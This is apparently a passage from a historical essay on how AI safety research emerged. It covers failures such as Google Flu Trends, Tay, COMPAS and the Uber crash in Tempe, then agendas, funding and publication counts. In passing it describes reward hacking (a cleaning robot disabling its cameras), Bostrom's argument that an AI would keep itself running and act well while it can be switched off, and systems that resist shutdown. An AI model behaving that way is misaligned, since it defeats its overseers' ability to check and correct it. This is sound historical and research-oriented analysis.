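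Part of the trouble came from how Google built the first version of Google Flu Trends. Its developers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance or because they also peak in winter. The developers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. Lazer and colleagues called the result "part flu detector, part winter detector". The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

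Google revised the model that year. Lazer and colleagues think the later overestimates probably came from changes to the search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. If so, Google caused the distribution shift that made its model inaccurate. Outsiders could not check this properly because Google never published the 45 search terms it used.

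Google Flu Trends' estimates were on average 56% further off than a simple model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year. But combining Google's estimates with the CDC figures cut Google's average error by more than half. Flu Trends was therefore unsuitable as a replacement for official statistics but useful as a supplement. Google announced some changes to the model in October 2013 and stopped publishing new estimates in 2015. Lazer and colleagues presented the case as a lesson about "big data" and hardly discussed AI. In a reply to other researchers, *Twitter* (2014), they added that the problems were not inherent to the field.

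### A chatbot and its users

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. Tay soon began posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. By 25 March Microsoft had taken it offline, and the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

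Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after failing to foresee how some users would treat it, and promised to bring it back only when the company could "better anticipate malicious intent". Five days later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and the bot posted about drugs.

The case fits the argument that Gilmer and colleagues made two years later about realistic attackers, because Tay's users could send the bot whatever they liked and did not need to calculate tiny changes to an input. However, it is weak evidence of change. Microsoft withdrew one product and made a promise, and neither shows that it tested its next product differently.

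### Risk scores for defendants

COMPAS, a product of Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It uses the answers to 137 questions, which defendants provide or officials fill in from records. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in May 2016 that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis and declined to share its exact calculations, which it considered proprietary.

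ProPublica did not need the calculations to check the results. It obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These are the results for black and white defendants from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

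| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those scored above 4, share who reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored above 4 (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored 4 or lower (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the second row was the right test. COMPAS did about equally well for both groups on that test, so a judge could read a higher-risk score the same way whatever the defendant's race.

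Both sides had their numbers roughly right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score which passes Northpointe's test will generally fail ProPublica's whenever the two groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs only arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* reoffend. Let FNR be the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the predictive value. The score correctly flags

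$$TP = pN\,(1-FNR)$$

people. PPV is the share of all flagged people who reoffend, so the number of people flagged wrongly must be

$$FP = TP \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are equal. If their base rates differ, the first factor differs, and so the false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups. With a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or 43%. With a base rate of 0.4, it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65, or 29%.

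ProPublica's counts necessarily satisfy the formula, with false positive rates of 44.8% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. Lowering the rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the score's predictive value for black defendants at 63%, would have meant missing about 62% of the black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%, which would have created a different disparity.

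*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a more general result about three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who do not. No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. This applies to human judges who estimate risk as much as to software.

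The mathematics does not settle whether COMPAS was fair. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that the harm depends on how courts use a score. If everyone above the cutoff got ten more months in jail than everyone below it, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups would pass that difference on to the courts.

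COMPAS had other weaknesses that received less attention than the argument over race. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it rated the reoffender as the higher risk about 64% of the time in ProPublica's data and 68% in Northpointe's own study, which described 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. Women rated high-risk also reoffended less often than men with the same rating (47.5% compared with 61.2%). Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

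The documented response came from researchers. Kleinberg and colleagues published a paper in September 2016, four months after ProPublica's story, and named the COMPAS dispute as one of their motivating examples. Chouldechova followed in October with a paper using data ProPublica had made public. Neither paper is evidence that any court changed its practice. Chouldechova warned against giving up data-driven assessment "on the basis of negative headlines", since such tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement.

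### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

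| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The system reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one |
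| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

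The sensors detected the woman in time, but the system never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Nor was it designed to brake hard to lessen an impact that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent. Uber also had the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switch off in autonomous mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations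 of the woman's movements with that braking active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That left only the operator to prevent the crash, and she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the actions of the pedestrian, whose blood contained methamphetamine. People are bad at watching automated systems for rare failures, and they tend to watch less closely as a system gets better. Yet Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the video from the cameras facing its operators.

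Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. A pedestrian crossing mid-block would have been an obvious entry in a hazard analysis. Uber knew about this hazard, since it trained its vehicle operators to watch for jaywalkers, but it relied on them to handle it.

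The changes after this crash are the best documented of the four cases. Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It had put a second person back in the car, added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The driving system now kept track of an object's earlier positions, accounted for jaywalkers and no longer delayed braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company had also set up a safety department under an experienced manager. Arizona did much less, and 20 months after the crash the NTSB found that the state still had no safety-focused process for approving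 tests.

### Why incident databases do not give a failure rate

These cases became well known because something went wrong, so they are not evidence of how often AI systems fail. The AI Incident Database collects many more reported incidents in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm" (Our World in Data, 2026). It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index.

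An incident enters the database only if someone has published a report about it. The entry for Tay, for example, includes Microsoft's own apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). The number of recorded incidents is therefore roughly a product of three quantities:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share of failures reported}$$

Suppose people use AI systems 100 million times in a year, one use in a million causes harm, and the press reports one harmful failure in ten. The database gains ten incidents. If use doubles the next year and the press reports 15% of failures, the database gains 30, although the systems are as safe as before. No one knows how many times AI systems are used or how many failures go unreported. Recorded incidents actually rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. If AI use grew by more than that and the press reported the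 same share of failures, incidents per use fell.

The total also depends on who counts and when. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a broader, automated method. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, AI News reported, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Editors also keep adding incidents from past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so the figures for the 2010s are not final. Entries also differ in scope, since one can cover a single crash or everything a chatbot posted.

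Calculating a failure rate requires a record of successes as well as failures. ProPublica could calculate error rates for COMPAS because it had scores and outcomes for 7,214 people, including those whose outcomes COMPAS had predicted correctly. Lazer and colleagues had an official figure to compare with each of Google's weekly estimates. The NTSB noted that Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but that count does not show how often they misjudged a pedestrian without a collision.

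### Did incidents cause the growth in research?

Research on AI safety began to grow around 2015, before Tay and the COMPAS story in 2016 and the Tempe crash in 2018. These failures may have sped up the growth, but they cannot have started it. Some of the field's most influential experiments are older still, such as the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013. Google Flu Trends failed early enough to have contributed, but the main analysis of that failure was addressed to people who work with large datasets.

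Research on AI and the safety of self-driving cars was growing before the Tempe crash of March 2018, the obvious candidate for a turning point. *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues, 2019) found 59 papers on the subject, 51 of them from between 2012 and April 2018, with steady growth from 2014. Almost none of these could have been a response to the crash. Of the 59 papers, 48 treated AI as a way to make driving safer, and only 11 treated it as a possible source of danger. The sample is small, but it suggests that interest in building self-driving cars drove much of the early growth.

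The evidence for a causal link is better for particular pieces of work, where the path from failure to response is documented. Both Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. cite the COMPAS dispute as a reason for their papers, and Uber changed its software and staffing after investigators and its own reviewers identified specific faults. These cases all concern safety in the broad sense. None of the four failures involved a highly capable system that escaped its operators' control, so they gave little direct support to concern about safety in the narrow sense.

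The response to ProPublica's findings depended on more than the failure it reported. Ten years earlier, in 2006, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had found much the same pattern when he studied another risk score in 532 men on a work-release programme. The score had wrongly classified 42.7% of the African Americans as high-risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. ProPublica later borrowed his method. Yet when the researcher Sarah Desmarais reviewed studies of such scores published before March 2013, she found no substantial body of American work on whether they were racially biased. By 2016 courts were using the scores more widely, ProPublica, a national news organisation, had presented its result to a large audience and released its data, and computer scientists and statisticians already working on fairness could use that data.

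## Research agendas, funding and conferences

In 2009 the AAAI panel was sceptical that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. In 2014 a philosopher drew AI researchers' attention back to the question, and by 2020 work called AI safety had research agendas, funders, jobs and regular workshops. However, much of the funding and most of the conferences were for safety in the broad sense.

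### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico letter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine as good as people at AI research could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, so the step from human level to far beyond it might be short. Greater intelligence would not make such a machine benevolent, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, as Omohundro had argued earlier. Its makers could not rely on testing it first, because a system that understood its situation might behave well while people could still switch it off. If Bostrom was right, good results on held-out test data would not show that such a system was safe. He concluded that researchers should work out how to control such a machine before anyone could build one.

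The book sold well, and journalists spread a simplified version of its argument. A few months before it came out, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark had published a similar warning with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook. Russell's involvement made it harder to dismiss the concern as coming from outsiders, although some deep learning researchers saw him as part of an older school of AI.

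In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tegmark led, held its first conference, in Puerto Rico. At the conference, Tegmark circulated a short open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". He was looking for common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was maligning the field. FLI published the letter on 12 January with more than 150 signatures, and the total later passed 8,000. The signatories included heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the founders of DeepMind, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015).

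The signatures show that a leading researcher could now publicly call AI safety worth studying without much risk of embarrassment. They are poor evidence of anything more, because signing took little effort and committed nobody to any work. Tegmark also wanted both camps to sign, so a signature does not show whether the person was worried about superintelligence, self-driving cars or the reputation of AI.

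### The research priorities paper

The letter came with a longer document that set out what the research might be. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term half starts with economics, law and ethics, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then turns to computer science under four headings, and the long-term half uses the same four:

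| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification ("Did I build the system right?") | Proving that a self-driving car obeys formal constraints | Proving things about a system that repeatedly modifies itself |
| Validity ("Did I build the right system?") | Writing requirements that have no unwanted consequences | Getting a system to learn human values that still apply in radically new situations |
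| Security | Stopping outsiders from exploiting software flaws | Building "containers" for AI systems that might themselves misbehave |
| Control ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?") | Handing over smoothly between a car and its driver | Designing systems that do not resist being switched off |

The difference between the first two headings is easiest to see in the form of a safety proof. An engineer proves a statement of the type

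$$\phi \Rightarrow \psi$$

where *φ* is an assumption about the environment and *ψ* is a requirement on the system's behaviour. The proof can be correct and the system can still do harm, either because *φ* is false in the real world or because *ψ* was the wrong thing to require. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second case with a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. It empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt over and over. OpenAI's boat in CoastRunners, which circled to hit the same targets, had the same flaw. The Tempe crash was closer to the first case, since Uber's software made no allowance for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk.

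Using the same headings in both halves implied that they covered one subject. An engineer who verified software for cars could see how that work was connected to the control of superintelligent machines without having to pursue the connection.

For readers who doubted the long-term half of the agenda, Russell and colleagues compare it to home insurance. People insure their homes although a fire is unlikely, so a modest investment in long-term safety is justified if the chance of human-level AI is "non-negligible". To show how badly experts can misjudge such chances, they note that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The argument is sound within limits. An insurance policy pays out by contract, whereas research done decades early may turn out to be useless, and the argument supports only a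 modest investment. Even so, some critics had called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest".

### One student's account of the resistance

David Krueger thought the document was too mild. He had started a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, largely because he was worried about human extinction. He describes his colleagues' reactions in *Diary of a Doomer*. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to machines replacing people, or had not really thought about it. He mostly found the last. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

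After *Superintelligence* came out, Krueger's supervisor Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, attributed the alarm to people reading too much science fiction. Bengio sent the research group a radio interview in which he played down the risk, along with an article critical of the open letter. Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists. He wrote that the priorities document did not convey enough urgency, and that this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". The thread received 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

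Krueger, a committed campaigner, wrote this account from memory more than a decade later, and it mainly covers one laboratory. It is more useful than most memoirs because he reproduces his email from the time. The long thread also fits his view that researchers engaged with the subject only because the publicity around Bostrom's book made them feel they had to defend themselves. Bengio later changed his mind and became a prominent advocate of work on these risks.

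Krueger recalls that by 2016 colleagues had mostly stopped mocking him. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. They had come to accept safety as a legitimate speciality, but few shared his concern.

### A cleaning robot and five problems

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the agenda that probably did most to make AI safety an acceptable subject in machine learning. *Concrete Problems* discusses accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It uses the example of an office-cleaning robot to consider where in the design process things could go wrong.

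The designers of a cleaning robot might give it the wrong objective. If they reward it only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because the direct route is faster. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its cameras or cover the mess with something opaque. Amodei and colleagues call the first problem a negative side effect and the second reward hacking.

Or the designers may know what they want but be unable to check often enough whether the system is doing it. The robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could ask the office staff whether they have lost anything, but it could not ask about every object on the floor. The problem of learning the right behaviour from so few checks is called scalable oversight.

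Even with the right objective, the robot can do harm because of how it learns. Safe exploration means that it should try different ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office may also be dangerous in a factory, which is the familiar problem of distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues worry most about systems that, under such a shift, make bad decisions without any sign that something is wrong.

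The section on side effects shows what they gained by putting these worries in the language of machine learning. A designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might break. A general remedy is to penalise change itself. In symbols, with *s₀* for the state of the office at the start, *sₜ* for its state now, *d* for a measure of distance between states and *λ* for the size of the penalty, the robot would maximise

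$$\text{task reward} - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

This fails quickly. The robot would resist every change, including those that people make, and might try to stop the staff from moving their own chairs. A better version compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing:

$$\text{task reward} - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_t^{\text{null}})$$

But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan could count as a constant feature of the room or as something that changes all the time.

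Another idea is to limit the robot's influence instead of its effects, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not plan to spill it. Researchers already had a measure of influence called empowerment, roughly the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into the future state of its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues explain why penalizing empowerment does not quite work either. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot penalized for having options might also smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

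None of these proposals solved the problem, but each failed for a reason that others could try to fix. Seventeen months later, researchers at DeepMind included a test for side effects in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. It gave other researchers a way to measure progress on Bostrom's worry about machines indifferent to everything outside their goals. In the test, an agent has to reach a goal in a small grid with a box in it, and is rewarded only for getting there. A performance score hidden from the agent drops by 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner, because the agent cannot undo either.

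"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" probably found readers where Bostrom had met annoyance mainly because its argument did not depend on superintelligence. The paper said there was no need to invoke "extreme scenarios" such as superintelligent agents, and that doing so could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. A reader could doubt everything in *Superintelligence* and still want a cleaning robot that doesn't knock over vases. Each problem also came with suggestions for experiments and, where possible, a review of earlier work, so it looked like the start of a research project. It helped that the authors were well-regarded machine learning researchers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still explains safety with the paper's five problems and a cleaning robot, now in a household, that might knock a towel onto itself to avoid seeing the mess.

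Recasting AI safety as a set of practical problems made concern about it harder to measure later. Amodei and colleagues note that safe exploration and distribution shift already had a sizeable literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. A researcher who had worked on distribution shift for years could now call that work AI safety without changing it or their beliefs about the future. Amodei and colleagues expected the practical problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable and took on more important roles, and did not see them as a substitute for the long-term ones.

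### Grants and the people behind them

Elon Musk's donation was the clearest result of the open letter. On 15 January 2015, three days after FLI published the letter, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, most of it for technical work on AI, according to an announcement by CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that he advised. He said he gave the money because "leading AI researchers" had called safety important. The letter persuaded him, though it may be weak evidence of what its signatories believed.

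Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July FLI chose 37 of them to share about $7 million over up to three years. The grants averaged about $190,000, although the largest was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). One project, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the new name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others were about AI that explains its decisions, human control of weapons and the economic effects of automation. The money went to leaders of the AI field as well as to its critics. Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the AAAI panel and was now the association's president, received a grant to study how a learning system can recognise a situation it cannot handle. Kumar also names a past president of the AAAI and the president of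 another major AI association among the winners.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It described the round as the first to seek out mainstream academics for work on the subject. It also reported that FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and that some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because such small grants were not worth the effort. Deep learning, the fastest-advancing part of AI, was under-represented. Open Philanthropy thought the greatest risk was that the research would not prove useful.

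Its own grants soon became larger. In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell. The grant was meant to establish AI safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). The centre received another $11,955,246 for five years in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). Bostrom's institute at Oxford received $1,995,425 in March 2017, as Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) lists $3.75 million over three years for MIRI in October 2017.

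The largest early grant went to OpenAI, which had started in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build safe AI. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant of $30 million over three years for the whole organisation, and a board seat for Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, who would help oversee safety and governance. It hoped to influence a laboratory that might become very important, and to give safety work more legitimacy.

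Safety funding looks as if it reached a turning point in 2017 if one counts Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, but its growth looks gradual otherwise. The grant was more than twice as large as Open Philanthropy's contribution to the FLI round and its first grants to the Berkeley centre, the Oxford institute and MIRI combined. However, according to the grant page, most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI.

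The disclosures on the same page show how small this circle of researchers and funders was. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with others, now worked at OpenAI. Both also advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Amodei had also helped Open Philanthropy review the FLI applications. Russell co-wrote the priorities paper, won one of the FLI grants and led the Berkeley centre. The agenda, the grant and the new centre were partly the work of the same few people, so they are not fully independent signs that the field was changing its mind. Philanthropy for the narrow kind of safety later grew much larger. By 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* listed more than 320 grants worth over $450 million.

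### DARPA's three programmes

The US military was meanwhile spending more than these donors on safety in the broad sense. In August 2016, DARPA called for proposals on explainable AI in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a website for its software. Teams built models that could explain their output, studied the psychology of explanation, and tested the results on data analysis and autonomous systems.

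The second programme, Assured Autonomy, dealt with the gap between safety engineering and learned systems. In its announcement, DARPA (2017) pointed out that existing methods of assurance assume that a system stops learning once it is in use. The alternative is to drive an autonomous vehicle until its accident record is demonstrably as good as a human driver's, and simple arithmetic shows why this is hard. If a car has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, its chance of covering *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than *p*, the car must complete enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

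$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show that it is as safe, a self-driving car would need to travel 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take almost 14 years to cover that distance, and a major software change could make the record out of date. DARPA therefore wanted tools that provide evidence of safety from a system's design and keep checking that the system is safe while it runs.

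The third programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), was a response to adversarial examples. "We've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities," its manager, Hava Siegelmann, said in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Earlier defences had each worked against particular attacks but failed against others, so GARD sought broader ones, starting with images. DARPA justified the work with the example of the altered stop sign, which Gilmer and colleagues had called unrealistic the year before. One award gave $3.1 million to a team at the University of Maryland (UMIACS, *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*). By the end of 2021, DARPA (2021) also described a testbed for evaluating defences as one of the programme's core objectives.

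DARPA's budget request, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), gives yearly figures in millions of dollars for the first two programmes and for the AI project that included both. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Fiscal year | Explainable AI | Assured Autonomy | Whole AI project | Share of the two programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17.4 | 15.7 | 69.2 | 48% |
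| 2019 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 96.9 | 38% |
| 2020 (requested) | 26.1 | 25.6 | 161.2 | 32% |

In 2018 alone, the two programmes received more than Open Philanthropy had promised OpenAI over three years. Their budgets then rose by more than half, but the DARPA project that included them grew faster, so their share fell. A growing sum is therefore weak evidence of growing priority. The project was only one of DARPA's budget lines for AI, so these figures do not show what happened to safety research across the agency.

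DARPA wanted commanders to trust learning systems enough to use them, and in its budget request it promised that Assured Autonomy would help the military deploy such systems "more rapidly and efficiently". That is a good reason to fund reliability research, but it is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's, since he wanted control methods to come before the machines. The technical work could still overlap. DARPA's plans for 2020 included monitors that detect when a system's surroundings have drifted away from its training data, which relates to the fifth problem that Amodei and colleagues described.

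### Safety teams and how many people worked in them

By 2017 both DeepMind and OpenAI employed researchers to work on safety in roughly the narrow sense. That year, researchers from the two companies jointly published a method for training an agent by showing a person pairs of short video clips of its behaviour and asking which was better. This was a form of scalable oversight, because the person had to judge only a small fraction of what the agent did. AI companies later used versions of the method, relatively obscure in 2017, to train chatbots, and it became a standard part of building AI products after 2022.

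Estimates of how many people did such work are rough. A public count from September 2025 lists 70 technical safety research organisations, with 620 full-time staff at those still active, and 45 governance and advocacy organisations, with 489. An earlier version estimated that about 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in governance and advocacy in 2022. The compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety.

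For 2020 there are two ways to get a figure out of the same data, and they disagree. The compiler fitted a curve in which technical staff grew by 21% a year. Working backwards from 2025 gives

$$\frac{620}{1.21^5} \approx 240$$

Adding up the staff of the 16 organisations that the list dates to 2020 or earlier gives an alternative estimate of 154. Neither estimate is a true headcount for 2020. The curve smooths over year-to-year changes, and the total of 154 uses recent staff numbers for old groups because the list has only one figure for each organisation. Some of the list's dates are also doubtful, such as 2016 for the start of Krueger's research group, when he was still a student.

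The count leaves out many academics who work on safety without using the label, and probably most of those at Chinese institutes. It also includes all 25 staff of a Cambridge centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter do relevant work, and it lists one organisation twice. Above all, it uses a fairly narrow definition that mostly excludes the DARPA teams, the fairness researchers and the engineers who test self-driving cars. Including them would give a much larger number. Even if the count is wrong by a factor of two or three, the people working full-time on safety in this narrow sense in 2020 probably numbered in the hundreds, in a field with many thousands of active researchers.

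### From workshops to impact statements

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so a regular event on a subject gives doctoral students a place to submit papers and find colleagues. The first such event in this area was a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which began at NeurIPS in December 2014, a month before the Puerto Rico letter. In February 2018 its community held a separate conference in New York, which later became FAccT, an annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The same month, the AAAI and the ACM started a joint conference on AI, ethics and society.

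Work labelled as safety moved more slowly. In 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* appeared, ICML hosted a workshop on reliable machine learning "in the wild". From 2019, two of the large general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, had recurring safety workshops. These were open to both definitions of safety, so a paper on testing a car's vision system could appear next to one on agents that resist being switched off. A workshop is easier to set up than a conference because organisers need only a room, a day and enough submissions, and the thousands of people at the main event don't have to attend.

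In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of the work's possible broader impact, covering ethical aspects and both good and bad consequences for society. This must have been new to many authors, since the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read had almost never mentioned possible harm. Letters, grants and workshops had attracted people who were already interested or who wanted the money, but the new rule also applied to researchers who had never thought about the subject.

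However, the impact statement requirement was very easy to meet. Researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society, and reviewers were not supposed to reject a paper solely because of its statement. Researchers could add the statement just before the deadline without having changed anything about their research. The following year NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement and moved the question of negative impacts into a checklist.

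## Counts of published papers

Several groups have tried to gauge how many researchers worked on AI safety by counting their papers. One group classed 0.3% of AI papers from 2019 as safety papers, while another put the share at about 2% for the years around then. Both found rapid growth. Much of the difference arises because the groups defined safety differently and divided by different totals.

### Searching for words

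The simplest method is to search a database for particular words. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar in January 2020 for work dated 1985 to 2019. They defined safety broadly, including ethics and policy as well as technical topics such as robustness, interpretability and fairness. For each topic they wrote a query and adjusted it until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant.

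Counts of published papers show a significant increase in research on AI safety and reliability from 2015. Interpretability contributed the most to this increase, and AI ethics and adversarial robustness also grew strongly. There was hardly any work on AI policy before 2018. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) attracted few papers throughout.

The 90% figure is the search's precision. A good search also needs high recall:

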